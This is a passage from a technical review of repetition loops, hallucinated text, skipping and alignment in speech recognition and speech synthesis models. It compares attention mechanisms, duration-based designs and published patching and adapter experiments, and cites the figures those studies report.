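Among the recognisers that include a language model, the share of loops rises with compression. Qwen3-ASR passes the encoder's vectors to the language model fairly directly. Granite first sends them through a Q-former, a small attention network that summarises each stretch of audio in a few vectors. A summary might leave out details that the language model needs to tell neighbouring moments apart, which would make it rely more on the text it has already written. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that heavy compression brings the loops back.

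The evidence that compression causes loops is only correlational, since the three families also differ in their training data, encoders and language models. Whisper-small looped the most, although it has no Q-former. The two Granite models share an encoder and the same compression, but on 511 undamaged recordings of Indian-accented English, the larger model inserted 158 words, 111 of them in loops, while the smaller inserted 42, none in loops. Compression therefore cannot be the only cause. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train models that differ only in compression.

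Loops are also hard to predict from the type of damage. For speakers from England, inserting a silence three quarters as long as the recording raised Whisper-large-v3's insertion rate from 0.8% to 22.1%. For Indian-accented speech, where the model had looped on the original recordings, the same change lowered the rate from 9.6% to 2.6%. Chance may explain part of this difference, since a few loops account for so much of either figure.

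Loops are rare in normal use. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,611 Whisper-large-v3 transcripts of business conference calls. Annotators found hallucinations, meaning fluent text with no basis in the audio, in 858 transcripts but loops in only 18.

Whisper's failure rate depends heavily on how a corpus selects its audio, so tests on carefully selected speech can understate the problem. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper-large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections. He counted a clip as a failure if the transcript repeated a token at least six times in a row or contained words where a speech detector found no speech. The model failed on 54.7% of unselected YouTube clips, 0.4% of clips from a corpus of podcasts and YouTube videos that its creators had cut to the speech, and 0.01% of clips of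 carefully selected read speech.

Even rare loops can greatly raise an error rate. One model Zolkepli tested, a version of Whisper that another group had adapted to Malay, had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech. Leaving out the roughly 1% of clips where the output had long runs of one token reduced this to 33.9%.

### Changing Whisper's cross-attention

*Beyond Transcription* reports the most direct test of whether cross-attention causes these loops. The researchers collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to make Whisper-large-v3 repeat itself. They had noticed that loops occurred when the speech was repetitive, the speaker switched languages, or the audio was noisy or fragmentary. For example, a speaker who said "hey" ten times could trigger hundreds of repetitions.

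Whisper's decoder has 32 layers. Each contains self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The researchers changed one of these components at a time. In a method called patching, they replaced the component's output with its output for a clean recording that caused no loop:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{loop}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{clean}}$$

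Here $a$ is the component's output, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to replace. They also tried ablation, which sets the output to zero.

Patching cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. Changing just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%. That percentage is not a whole number of the 102 recordings, so it may refer to a smaller group or to the amount of repeated text.

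This is much stronger evidence than an attention plot, because the loops stopped when the researchers changed one component. However, it does not show that the attention weights were wrong, because patching replaces the whole output of cross-attention, which depends on both the weights and the encoder vectors they multiply. The replacement also comes from a different recording, so it carries no information about the decoder's position in the current one. It may end the loop just by disturbing it.

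Another experiment in the same paper shows that poor encoder vectors can be enough to start a loop. The researchers skipped the last few of the encoder's 32 layers and gave the decoder the unfinished vectors. From layer 27 onwards Whisper began to loop, most consistently at layer 30, and around 60% of the samples showed this pattern. With all 32 layers, the same decoder transcribed the speech fluently, so the difference must have come from the vectors it received.

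The researchers say that developers could adjust the cross-attention components to suppress errors "without degrading core performance". They give no error rate for ordinary speech after patching, so we do not know whether normal transcription would suffer. A transcript without a loop can still be wrong. The researchers searched hundreds of heads on about a hundred recordings, so they may have overestimated the importance of the best one, and the result may not apply to other versions of Whisper. Zolkepli ran a version with four decoder layers on real recordings that had made Whisper-large-v3 loop, and it looped on only 17.2% of them.

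Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *NPUsper*, found a similar connection between attention and repetition while adapting Whisper to mobile phones. Whisper was trained on 30-second windows of audio, so transcription software usually pads shorter audio to that length. Without padding, the model repeated more words and phrases. When the researchers deleted the text that continued past the end of the correct transcript, the error rate fell close to the rate with full padding, which showed that the model had mostly transcribed the speech correctly and then failed to stop.

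Their system uses cross-attention to detect this moment. For each new content word, it averages the last decoder layer's attention over all heads and compares the result with that for the previous content word. It then finds the frame where attention rose most and the frame where it fell most. If attention fell four seconds into the audio and rose two seconds in, for example, it has moved backwards, so the system discards the new word and stops. Lee and colleagues report that this keeps accuracy comparable to that of slower systems. A backward jump is therefore a useful warning, although it could be a result of the repetition rather than its cause.

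Signs of hallucination also appear outside cross-attention. Jasiński and colleagues trained separate detectors on the outputs of self-attention, cross-attention and whole decoder layers. The detectors performed similarly, with AUCs of 0.875, 0.861 and 0.870 respectively, which suggests that invented text affects the whole decoder. This does not contradict the patching results, because very few of the hallucinations in their data were loops.

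### Text where nobody speaks

Whisper also writes text when there is no speech to transcribe. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper-large-v3 wrote words for 62% of clips of room noise, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds. Keung and colleagues got no garbled text when they tested their attention model on digital silence and white noise, though Battenberg and colleagues' attention model had started to loop on a silent clip.

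Audio without speech has no correct alignment, so the decoder should predict the end-of-sequence token at once. Developers can teach it to do so with silent and noisy examples whose correct transcript is empty, but the model may then stop too readily. The training of the version adapted to Malay included such examples, and it reduced invented text but increased deletions. The model wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which someone actually repeated a word or phrase.

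Zolkepli therefore added examples of the opposite kind. Whisper tends to invent the same phrases, such as "thank you for watching", so he synthesized 22,845 clips in which a voice actually says them. He trained 66 versions of Whisper-large-v3, half of them with these clips. Most versions used adapters, small sets of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Some adapters changed only the attention layers, and others changed the feed-forward layers as well.

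The main test used 4,421 real clips in which a speech detector found no voice. The original model output words for 99.9% of them. After training with the spoken phrases, the versions with attention-only adapters output words for 76% to 91% of the clips. The versions that also had feed-forward adapters did so for 24% to 81%, and they were better in all 15 direct comparisons. The number of new weights does not explain the difference, since an adapter with 14 million weights that covered both kinds of layer lowered the share to 69.5%, while an attention-only adapter with 63 million, trained at the same learning rate, lowered it only to 89.6%.

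The experiment does not fully support Zolkepli's conclusion that learning to stop "lives in the feed-forward layers", because it included no adapters that changed only those layers. The attention-only adapters changed self-attention and cross-attention together, so the experiment also provides little evidence about either one. Without the spoken phrases, the versions with feed-forward adapters lost their advantage and were better in only 7 of 15 comparisons. Also adapting the feed-forward layers evidently helped only when the training data taught the model to distinguish a real phrase from an invented one.

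This does not necessarily conflict with *Beyond Transcription*, where changing cross-attention stopped most loops and changing the feed-forward blocks did nothing, because the two experiments tested different failures. The patching experiment interrupted loops, mostly on speech, whereas the adapters taught the model to write nothing when there was no speech. Loops occurred on only 0.8% of Zolkepli's voice-free clips even before training, so his results cannot show which layers would prevent them. Replacing a component's output during one transcription is also very different from training its weights.

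The version Zolkepli considers best wrote words for 47.8% of the voice-free clips and recognised 82.7% of the genuinely spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. However, the training made ordinary transcription somewhat worse. This version's word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, so an English test alone would have missed most of the damage.

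Changes to the encoder can reduce invented text too. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each encoder vector as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They adjusted the ten features most closely associated with hallucination and passed the altered vectors on. They compared this with Calm-Whisper, an earlier method that changes certain self-attention heads in the decoder. The table shows how often Whisper-large-v3's built-in filter failed to reject the model's output for city sounds without speech.

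| Change to the model | Output not rejected | Word error rate, clean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 2.1% |
| Ten features in the last encoder layer | 30.7% | 2.4% |
| Decoder self-attention heads switched off | 24.1% | 3.6% |
| The same heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.2% |

On one Chinese test, the encoder method raised the character error rate from 9.3% to 42.9%, probably in part because the autoencoder had not been trained on Chinese speech. Invented text became less frequent after changes to the encoder, to the decoder's self-attention, or to attention and feed-forward layers together. Fixing a fault by changing one component is therefore weak evidence that the fault began there. This also applies to the cross-attention head that stopped Whisper's loops.

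## Speech synthesis with an encoder and decoder: constraining or replacing attention

A speech synthesiser has a simpler alignment problem than a translator or a speech recogniser, because it should speak every sound in the text once and in order. Designers can therefore build some or all of the conditions for a correct alignment (locality, monotonicity and completeness) into the model rather than have it learn them. Some designs limit which parts of the text the model can attend to at each step, and others replace attention with a predicted duration for every phoneme.

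### Monotonic attention

Monotonic attention comes from *Online and Linear-Time Attention by Enforcing Monotonic Alignments*, which aimed at speed rather than reliability. Ordinary attention scores the whole input at every output step, so it needs the complete input before it can begin. Monotonic attention instead reads forward from the position where it last stopped. It turns the score of that position into a probability of stopping there:

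$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-e_{ij})}$$

At each input position, the attention mechanism either stops or moves to the next one, until it reaches the end of the input. When it stops, the decoder receives the vector at that position instead of an average of the vectors at different positions.

This "hard" attention guarantees locality and monotonicity but not completeness, because it can skip any number of tokens in a single output step. If it is on token 2 and the probability of stopping is 0.3 at every token, it stays on token 2 with probability 0.3 and moves to token 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With probability 0.49, it skips token 3 and produces no sound for it. It advances by 2.3 tokens per step on average, so at 80 frames per second it would get through a 40-phoneme sentence in about a fifth of a second.

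An all-or-nothing choice is hard to train, because training works by making small changes to a network and measuring their effect. During training, the model therefore uses the probability of having stopped at each position as that position's attention weight:

$$m_{ij} = \alpha_{i-1,j} + (1-p_{i,j-1})\,m_{i,j-1} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{ij} = p_{ij}\,m_{ij}$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the probability of reaching position $j$ at step $i$. It is the sum of the weight already at position $j$ and the probability of moving on from position $j-1$. In the example, this gives weights of 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on.

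### Moving at most one position

He and colleagues add the rule that attention may move by at most one position per output step, and call the result stepwise monotonic attention. Weight at position $j$ must then either have been there already or have come from position $j-1$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = p_{ij}\,\alpha_{i-1,j} + (1-p_{i,j-1})\,\alpha_{i-1,j-1}$$

If all the weight is on token 2 and $p$ is 0.3, then 0.3 stays there and 0.7 moves to token 3. Suppose that at the next step $p$ is 0.3 for token 2 and 0.9 for token 3. The weights become 0.09 on token 2, 0.84 on token 3 and 0.07 on token 4. No weight can have reached token 5.

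With hard choices, attention must stop at every earlier phoneme before it can reach the last one. It can still stay on one phoneme for too long, and the decoder can still end the speech too early, since the rule does not affect how the decoder predicts the end.

To compare the mechanisms, He and colleagues trained several versions of Tacotron 2 on 20.8 hours of speech by one professional speaker. One version used forward attention, an earlier method that adjusts the ordinary attention weights using those from the previous step. The table shows the number of word errors in the 292 hard sentences (9,047 words).

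| Attention | Collapse | Repeated | Skipped | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-aware (standard Tacotron 2) | 2,207 | 79 | 22 | 25.5% |
| Monotonic, hard | – | 10 | 2,660 | 29.5% |
| Forward | 90 | 218 | 493 | 8.9% |
| Stepwise monotonic, soft | 63 | 37 | 10 | 1.2% |

On its own, forbidding backward moves replaced collapse with skipping and slightly increased the total number of errors. Both failures probably begin when no position in unfamiliar text scores clearly higher than the others. Softmax weights still have to sum to one, so ordinary attention spreads them across the positions and the speech becomes gibberish. Monotonic attention keeps moving forward because no position scores high enough to stop at, and it can't go back. However, the model with monotonic attention often recovered after a skip and read the rest of the sentence intelligibly.

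Under the stepwise rule, an uncertain model only has to choose between the current phoneme and the next one. A wrong choice makes a sound slightly too long or too short, and the model can compensate at the following steps. The models differed only in their attention, and all of them used their own earlier output to generate the next step. The drop from 2,308 wrong words to 110 is therefore strong evidence that better attention is enough to prevent most errors on such sentences.

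### Why soft weights can still blur

The stepwise results in the table come from soft attention, which He and colleagues used both in training and at inference. They did not switch to hard attention at inference because the decoder's input would then differ from its input in training. In training, the decoder receives a weighted average that often includes a little of the next phoneme, and it may learn to use this to prepare for the next sound. With hard attention, it receives only one vector at a time. On a plain narrative sentence, the hard version produced an incorrect rising tone, and the researchers heard similar problems in other samples.

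Soft attention avoids this mismatch but loses the strict guarantees. Each share of the weight can only stay or move forward, but different shares can move at different times, so the weight can spread over many positions. The position with the most weight can even move backwards. Suppose token 2 has a weight of 0.4 and token 5 has 0.6. If the weight on token 2 stays while half of the weight on token 5 moves to token 6, tokens 2, 5 and 6 have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Token 2 now has the most weight, and the listener may hear an earlier sound again. This could explain some of the 37 repeated words, although the decoder may also repeat words for other reasons.

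With basic monotonic attention, keeping the soft weights made the results worse, as in the gradual collapse described earlier. On the same unfamiliar text, the stepwise version kept nearly all its weight on one position at a time. He and colleagues believe that the stricter rule forces the model to learn to choose confidently. They also added random noise to the scores during training, which encourages probabilities close to 0 or 1 because the noise has little effect on extreme scores.

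Listeners also compared the systems on 80 sentences like those in the training data and 80 news sentences. On the news sentences, they preferred standard Tacotron 2 to hard monotonic attention by 54% to 15%, with the rest undecided. They preferred soft stepwise attention to standard Tacotron 2 by 40% to 31%, but the difference was not significant. The stepwise rule thus did not measurably reduce naturalness, though the test used only one voice.

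### Attention that ignores content

Another way to prevent attention from confusing similar words is to score input positions without comparing their content. In "call me back then call me later", the repeated "call" cannot cause a tie if the scores do not depend on the words. Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2019) tested two such mechanisms in *Location-Relative Attention Mechanisms For Robust Long-Form Speech Synthesis*. In both, each step's attention depends on where the previous step's attention was.

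One is a version of GMM (Gaussian mixture model) attention, which uses moving bell-shaped curves and which Chiu and colleagues also used in speech recognition. The original method uses an exponential function to keep the moves positive, so a network output of 5 moves a curve by about 148 positions. The improved version uses the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which moves it by about 5. GMM attention can still look backwards, because the curves have no sharp edges and the decoder can widen them or shift its weight to a curve further back.

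The other mechanism, dynamic convolution attention, keeps the form of the location-aware score but drops the terms for the encoder vector and the decoder state:

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(U f_{ij} + T g_{ij} + b) + r_{ij}$$

As before, $f_{ij}$ comes from trained filters that slide over the previous weights. The term $g_{ij}$ comes from filters that the model recomputes at each step from the decoder's state, so attention can stay on a long vowel or move quickly past a short consonant. The last term, $r_{ij}$, is the logarithm of the output of a filter set by hand. This filter allows moves of 0 to 10 positions, with an average of one. Any position outside that range gets a value of −1,000,000, so it receives practically no attention. Attention therefore cannot move backwards, but it can still skip a few phonemes.

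Battenberg and colleagues trained models on two sets of audiobook recordings, one with clips of up to five seconds and the other up to ten. They had the models read 1,034 passages of 10 to 299 words from the *Harry Potter* novels, and transcribed the speech with a recogniser. With content-only attention, the character error rate rose sharply as soon as the passages were longer than the longest training clips. With Tacotron 2's location-aware attention, this happened at about three times that length. Both new mechanisms worked across the whole range of lengths.

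On ordinary sentences, listeners rated location-aware attention and the two new mechanisms about equally natural, at around 4.3 out of 5. In ten short training runs on the longer clips, each of the two new mechanisms failed once to learn an alignment, while location-aware attention learned one every time, but more slowly. Such a failure shows up early, so little training is wasted when developers restart.

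Researchers disagree about which attention mechanism is best. In He and colleagues' test, GMM attention was only slightly more reliable than standard Tacotron 2, and listeners clearly preferred the speech generated with stepwise attention. Shen and colleagues compared GMM, monotonic, stepwise and dynamic convolution attention in a preliminary experiment and found GMM attention best. Differences between versions of GMM attention may explain some of the disagreement. He and colleagues cite the original 2013 design, which often failed to align in Battenberg and colleagues' training runs.

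### A window during use

Developers can also restrict attention after training by letting the model attend only to a few positions around the expected one. In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Text-to-Speech*, Peng, Ping and colleagues (2019) tested such a window on Deep Voice 3 and on their own model, ParaNet. ParaNet uses attention but produces all frames at once, so it does not build on its own earlier output. They used 100 difficult sentences like those in the earlier Deep Voice 3 test and counted each type of error at most once per sentence.

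| Model | Window | Repeated | Mispronounced | Skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Voice 3 | no | 12 | 10 | 15 | 37 |
| Deep Voice 3 | yes | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| ParaNet | no | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| ParaNet | yes | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The window removed almost four fifths of Deep Voice 3's errors, even though the model still generated speech from its own earlier output. Without a window, ParaNet made about a third as many errors as Deep Voice 3. Many of the errors may therefore occur only when the decoder has gone slightly wrong and attention is also free to shift to the wrong place as a result. However, ParaNet also has more decoder layers, which may account for some of the difference between the models. A version of ParaNet with 6 layers instead of 17 made 26 errors without a window.

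ParaNet also depends on another model's attention. During training, it copies the alignments of a synthesiser that, unlike ParaNet, predicts each step from its own earlier output. When Peng and colleagues left out this copying, the result was mostly noise.

ParaNet's window follows the position a speaker would reach at a constant speaking rate. Real speakers pause and change speed, so any restriction on the pace of attention may harm speech that needed no correction. Valentini-Botinhao and King (2021), in *Detection and analysis of attention errors in sequence-to-sequence text-to-speech*, tested this with DCTTS, a synthesiser that forces attention to stay near the current phoneme. They chose sentences that the model read without serious errors both with and without this restriction. In 4,398 comparisons, 49 listeners preferred the unrestricted version 63.2% of the time.

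The restriction still helps with sentences that go wrong, and coverage scores for nearly 8,000 sentences from a novel suggested more errors without it. Valentini-Botinhao and King could also detect most bad sentences from the attention matrix alone. A synthesiser could therefore try each sentence without the restriction first and apply it only if the attention looked faulty, though they did not test this.

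### Durations instead of attention

Ren and colleagues removed the attention between text and speech in FastSpeech. A small network predicts how many frames each phoneme should last, and a "length regulator" copies the phoneme's vector that many times. Four phonemes with durations of 2, 2, 3 and 1 become eight vectors, which a second network turns into sound all at once. Multiplying the durations by 1.3 and rounding gives 3, 3, 4 and 1, which slows the speech down. Each frame belongs to one phoneme, the order is fixed, and no phoneme is missing as long as its duration rounds to at least one frame. The total length is also set in advance, so the model cannot stop too early or run on.

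On the 50 hard sentences, FastSpeech did not repeat or skip anything, whereas a transformer with attention made at least one such error in 17 sentences and Tacotron 2 in 12. Listeners rated the three voices almost equally (3.84 for FastSpeech, 3.88 for the transformer and 3.86 for Tacotron 2). Unlike the other two, FastSpeech also does not build on its own earlier output, so this result alone cannot show which change prevented the errors.

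FastSpeech learns its durations from the same transformer that failed on 17 of the sentences. Ren and colleagues ran the transformer on its training sentences under teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier speech. They picked the attention head whose alignment was closest to a diagonal and counted the frames that attended most to each phoneme. Attention is far more reliable under these conditions, so FastSpeech could learn good durations from a transformer that fails in harder ones.

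The Non-Attentive Tacotron of Shen and colleagues separates the two changes. It replaces attention with durations, but its decoder still produces one frame at a time from its own earlier output. Instead of copying each vector, the model places a bell curve at the centre of each phoneme's time span and mixes the vectors according to the height of the curves:

$$c_j = \frac{d_j}{2} + \sum_{k<j} d_k \qquad\qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(i;\, c_j, \sigma_j^2)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(i;\, c_k, \sigma_k^2)}$$

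Here $d_j$ is the duration of phoneme $j$, $c_j$ is the centre of its time span, $\sigma_j$ is a learned width and $w_{ij}$ is the phoneme's weight at frame $i$. If three phonemes last 6, 4 and 10 frames, their centres are at 3, 8 and 15. If every width is 2, the second phoneme has 96% of the weight at frame 8. At frame 6, where the first phoneme ends, the first two phonemes have 35% and 65%. These weights resemble those of attention that is working correctly, but they depend only on the durations and widths, not on the speech generated so far.

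Listeners rated the naturalness of the speech 4.41 out of 5 with this gradual transition, but only 4.13 when the model simply copied the vectors. Real recordings scored 4.42, and Tacotron 2 scored 4.35 with location-aware attention and 4.37 with GMM attention.

The models then synthesized speech from 354,000 sentences in the LibriTTS corpus and 100,000 longer sentences from the web, some of which contained programming code. The table shows the unaligned duration ratio, which measures extra sound, and the share of deleted words.

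| Model | Extra sound, LibriTTS | Deleted words, LibriTTS | Extra sound, web | Deleted words, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2, location-aware attention | 17.0% | 0.4% | 46.0% | 4.4% |
| Tacotron 2, GMM attention | 3.8% | 0.1% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| Durations from an aligner | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| Durations learned without an aligner | 0.22% | 0.7% | 0.53% | 3.2% |

Extra sound almost disappeared when the model used durations from an aligner. The decoder still received its own earlier output, so exposure bias alone cannot explain Tacotron 2's long stretches of babble and silence. But durations also determine when the model stops, and much of Tacotron 2's extra sound came after the end of the sentence, so some of the improvement came from stopping on time rather than from following the text correctly.

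### Where the durations come from

The main drawback of this approach is that training requires the duration of each phoneme in the recordings. Shen and colleagues obtained the durations from a separate aligner based on hidden Markov models, which can be hard to train with little data, poor recordings or unclear pronunciation. They therefore also trained a version without duration labels. During training, a helper network uses attention to find each phoneme in the real recording and gives the duration predictor a few numbers that describe it. When generating speech, the model receives only the text.

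Listeners rated this version almost as highly as the one with an aligner (4.31 against 4.37), but it was less reliable. On the web sentences, its word error rate was 15.3%, against 13.0% for Tacotron 2 with location-aware attention, although it produced far less extra sound. When it failed, it typically produced silence or babble for part of the sentence, even though the predicted durations looked reasonable. A synthesiser can therefore lose words even when it has no attention between text and speech and its alignment looks roughly correct.

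*Glow-TTS* describes a model that finds the durations in its own training data. At each training step, it searches for the most probable path through the text, then improves the network on the assumption that this path is correct. If $z_i$ is the model's internal representation of frame $i$, and phoneme $j$ predicts a value of $\mu_j$ with a spread of $\sigma_j$, the best total up to that point is

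$$Q_{i,j} = \ln \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \sigma_j^2) + \max(Q_{i-1,j-1},\ Q_{i-1,j})$$

The Optimal Alignment Score uses almost the same calculation, but here the path must begin at the first phoneme and end at the last, so it cannot leave out the end of a sentence. The search takes less than 2% of the training time. When the model synthesizes speech, there is no recording to search, so it uses a duration predictor trained on the paths and generates all frames at once.

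The Glow-TTS paper compares the model with Tacotron 2 on the 100 difficult sentences from Peng and colleagues' test. Tacotron 2 made three errors and Glow-TTS made four. These sentences contain acronyms and repeated words but are mostly short, averaging about 60 characters with a maximum of 315, so a model can do well on them and still fail on long passages of plain prose. The paper also tests both models on 227 passages from a *Harry Potter* novel, the longest over 800 characters. Tacotron 2's character error rate began to rise beyond about 260 characters, while Glow-TTS remained reliable.

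Duration models must set the timing of a sentence before producing any sound, which can make speech monotonous if the predictor learns only average durations. *Robust and Unbounded Length Generalization in Autoregressive Transformer-Based Text-to-Speech* (Battenberg, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Non-Attentive Tacotron without an aligner as monotonous and robotic, although its clear pronunciation gave it a very low error rate and some listeners liked it. Most of the paper's authors had worked on the 2019 attention study.

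### When the transcript is wrong

The rule that every phoneme must correspond to some sound assumes that the speaker read exactly what the transcript says. Fong, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequence-to-Sequence Text-to-Speech Models...*, tested how ordinary attention behaves when the transcripts are wrong. They altered half of the transcripts in LJSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings with an average of 17 words per sentence. In separate training sets, they added five random words to each altered transcript, deleted five, replaced five, or replaced the whole transcript with the output of a speech recogniser with a word error rate of 34.8%.

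Added words did little harm because attention skipped over them. Deleted and replaced words were a bigger problem because they left parts of the recording with no matching text. In plots for one training sentence, the model spread its attention almost uniformly over the text for those parts. This is the pattern of attention collapse, but it is reasonable here because no position in the text is correct. Training on such examples might make a model more likely to collapse on a correct text, but Fong and colleagues did not test this directly.

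In a listening test with 35 people, the model trained with added words scored higher than the one trained on all the correct transcripts. The added words probably didn't cause the improvement, because a model trained on only the unaltered half of the data also scored higher than the one trained on all the correct transcripts. Differences in how long each model trained on each sentence may have affected the scores. The model trained with added words produced clearly better speech than the models trained with deleted words, replaced words or the recogniser's output.

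Fong and colleagues left attention unrestricted during training because it had to skip words to cope with errors in the transcripts. Strict stepwise attention and the Glow-TTS search cannot skip words, so if a transcript contained five words that nobody had spoken, either method would have to assign them some of the audio from neighbouring words. A mechanism that allows no skipping therefore needs more accurate transcripts, or some way to give unspoken words almost no time.

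### Very Attentive Tacotron

Very Attentive Tacotron, which Battenberg and colleagues introduced in 2024, guides attention without forcing it onto a single phoneme. It is an encoder-decoder transformer based on the T5 language model architecture. Many cross-attention heads compare content, as in other transformers, but the model also tracks its approximate position in the text as a single number, $a_i$. A small recurrent network adds a positive amount to this number at every output step.

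Each cross-attention head then adds a bias to its scores, which depends on how far a text position $j$ is from $a_i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \beta(a_i - j)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and each head learns its own function $\beta$. Cross-attention normally has no measure of distance. The alignment position provides one by marking where in the text the current frame belongs.

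Suppose the text is "call me back then call me later", and the model has just generated speech for the first four words, so its alignment position is at the second "call". In the earlier example, both copies of "call" had a score of 3 and the other words scored 0, which gave each copy a weight of 0.44. Adding a bias of $-(a_i-j)^2/2$, with positions counted in words, lowers the score of the first "call" by 8 because it is four words away. The second "call" then gets a weight of 0.93 and the first only 0.0003. A head with a wider window would distinguish less between the two copies but could use more of the surrounding text, for example to choose the right intonation.

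Very Attentive Tacotron learns the alignment position in training, without durations or a separate aligner, because the bias changes gradually with the position. T5 stores biases only for certain whole-number distances, so Very Attentive Tacotron interpolates between them. At a distance of 2.5, for example, the bias is halfway between those for 2 and 3. A small change to the alignment position therefore has a small effect on the output, which training can use to improve the position. Beyond a distance of 64 encoder positions, the bias falls by an additional 1 for every position, which strongly limits attention at distances that rarely or never occurred in training.

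Battenberg and colleagues compared the model with an almost identical one without the alignment position. They trained both on clips of up to 9.6 seconds. The table shows character error rates on ordinary test sentences up to 20 seconds long.

| Speech | Audiobook voice | LibriTTS |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Very Attentive Tacotron | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Same design without the alignment position | 10.2% | 10.7% |
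| Tacotron with GMM attention | 3.7% | – |
| Non-Attentive Tacotron without an aligner | – | 3.3% |

The repeated-word test used three sentences, such as "I am really, super duper tired", each with one word repeated one to nine times. Very Attentive Tacotron read all 27 versions correctly. The model without the alignment position made errors in 14. Most were off by one repetition, but one output contained a word 52 times instead of nine. Errors occurred with as few as two repetitions and in speech shorter than the longest training clips, so length was not the only problem.

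The researchers tested long text with 1,034 passages of 100 to 1,500 characters, the longest of which take about 90 seconds to read aloud. Soon after the speech exceeded 9.6 seconds, the model without the alignment position began to drop or repeat whole clauses and sometimes babbled. Very Attentive Tacotron remained reliable up to the longest passages, which were over nine times the length of its training clips.

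Both models have the same training objective and the same kind of decoder, which builds on its own output. Their speech was equally natural in direct comparisons. The alignment position therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference, making this one of the clearest tests of how much a model benefits from tracking its position in the text. Listeners preferred Very Attentive Tacotron to the older Tacotron with GMM attention, but the older model was trained on only one speaker's recordings.

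The design does not guarantee that the model will speak all of the text, because the alignment position can still move too far in one step. Its reliability has been shown only by experiment, and so far only for English. Training takes 12% to 20% longer because the model has to compute the alignment positions one after another. The method is best suited to tasks in which input and output follow broadly the same order. Battenberg and colleagues expect the model to cope with departures from that order, for example when the text contains digits or symbols not yet written out as words, because the heads can still compare content within a wide window.

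## Skipping and repetition in speech synthesis built on language models

Synthesisers with predicted durations or restricted attention rarely skip or repeat words, but both failures returned when developers began building synthesisers on language models. In these systems, an audio codec first turns recordings into sequences of tokens, often 12 to 75 per second. A language model then learns to predict each audio token from the text and the earlier audio. The model needs no phoneme durations, can learn from tens of thousands of hours of ordinary recordings, and can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

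The drawback is that these models lose most of the earlier protection against skipping and repetition. The model has to predict where the speech ends, it continues from its own output, and it usually picks each token partly at random. Nothing forces it to read the text in order. *VALL-E R* (2024) points out that the older monotonic mechanisms all rely on an encoder and a decoder, whereas most of the newer models are decoder-only and have no separate cross-attention to restrict.

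*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), which introduced VALL-E, an early speech synthesizer built on a language model, reports missed and duplicated words and attributes them to unconstrained attention. *ELLA-V* (2024) describes a successor that interleaves phonemes with audio tokens, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes one that takes recent repetition into account when it picks a token. In *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (2024), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues used a model with both an encoder and a decoder and found that some cross-attention heads learned the alignment between text and speech by themselves. Adding a CTC loss and a near-diagonal starting pattern for attention strengthened this alignment and cut the character error rate on 100 difficult texts from 9.0% to 3.9%.

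Current systems still have trouble with unusual text. *LLaDA-TTS* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for seven recent synthesisers on a public Chinese test. Their error rates range from 0.9% to 2.3% on ordinary sentences, close to the 1.3% for human recordings, and from 6.7% to 10.3% on 400 hard sentences, which include tongue twisters.

### Alignment heads that nobody designed

Alignment heads emerge in training because knowing which phoneme comes next makes the next audio token much easier to predict. In *Attention-Constrained Inference for Robust Decoder-Only Text-to-Speech*, Hankun Wang, Chenpeng Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such heads in four VALL-E-type models. They ran each model on five recordings with the correct text and scored every head on how widely it spread its attention over the text and how far it strayed from the true alignment. Each model had between one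 and four heads that did well on both measures, all in a single early layer. When the speech skipped or repeated something, the attention path in these heads also skipped or repeated.

Other groups found alignment heads in quite different models. In CosyVoice2, Wang, Du and colleagues (who also proposed the Optimal Alignment Score) located them mainly in layers 8 and 9 of 24. Fan and colleagues found them in a model that starts with all its audio tokens hidden and fills in several at a time over a fixed number of rounds. They describe this attention pattern as impossible in a model that can attend only to earlier tokens, but CosyVoice2 and VALL-E are both such models. Fan and colleagues' model started from the trained weights of CosyVoice 3, so it may have inherited the heads.

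An attention head that follows the text might reflect the model's position in the text without affecting it. Hankun Wang and colleagues tested this by restricting the heads while the model generated speech. At each step, their method finds the left-to-right path that best fits a head's attention so far. It then blocks the head from attending to text more than a few tokens from the end of that path. The table shows word error rates on 500 sentences for a model with 16 heads per layer.

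| Heads restricted | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.78% |
| The best alignment head | 4.28% |
| Both alignment heads | 4.14% |
| All 16 heads in the same layer | 4.76% |

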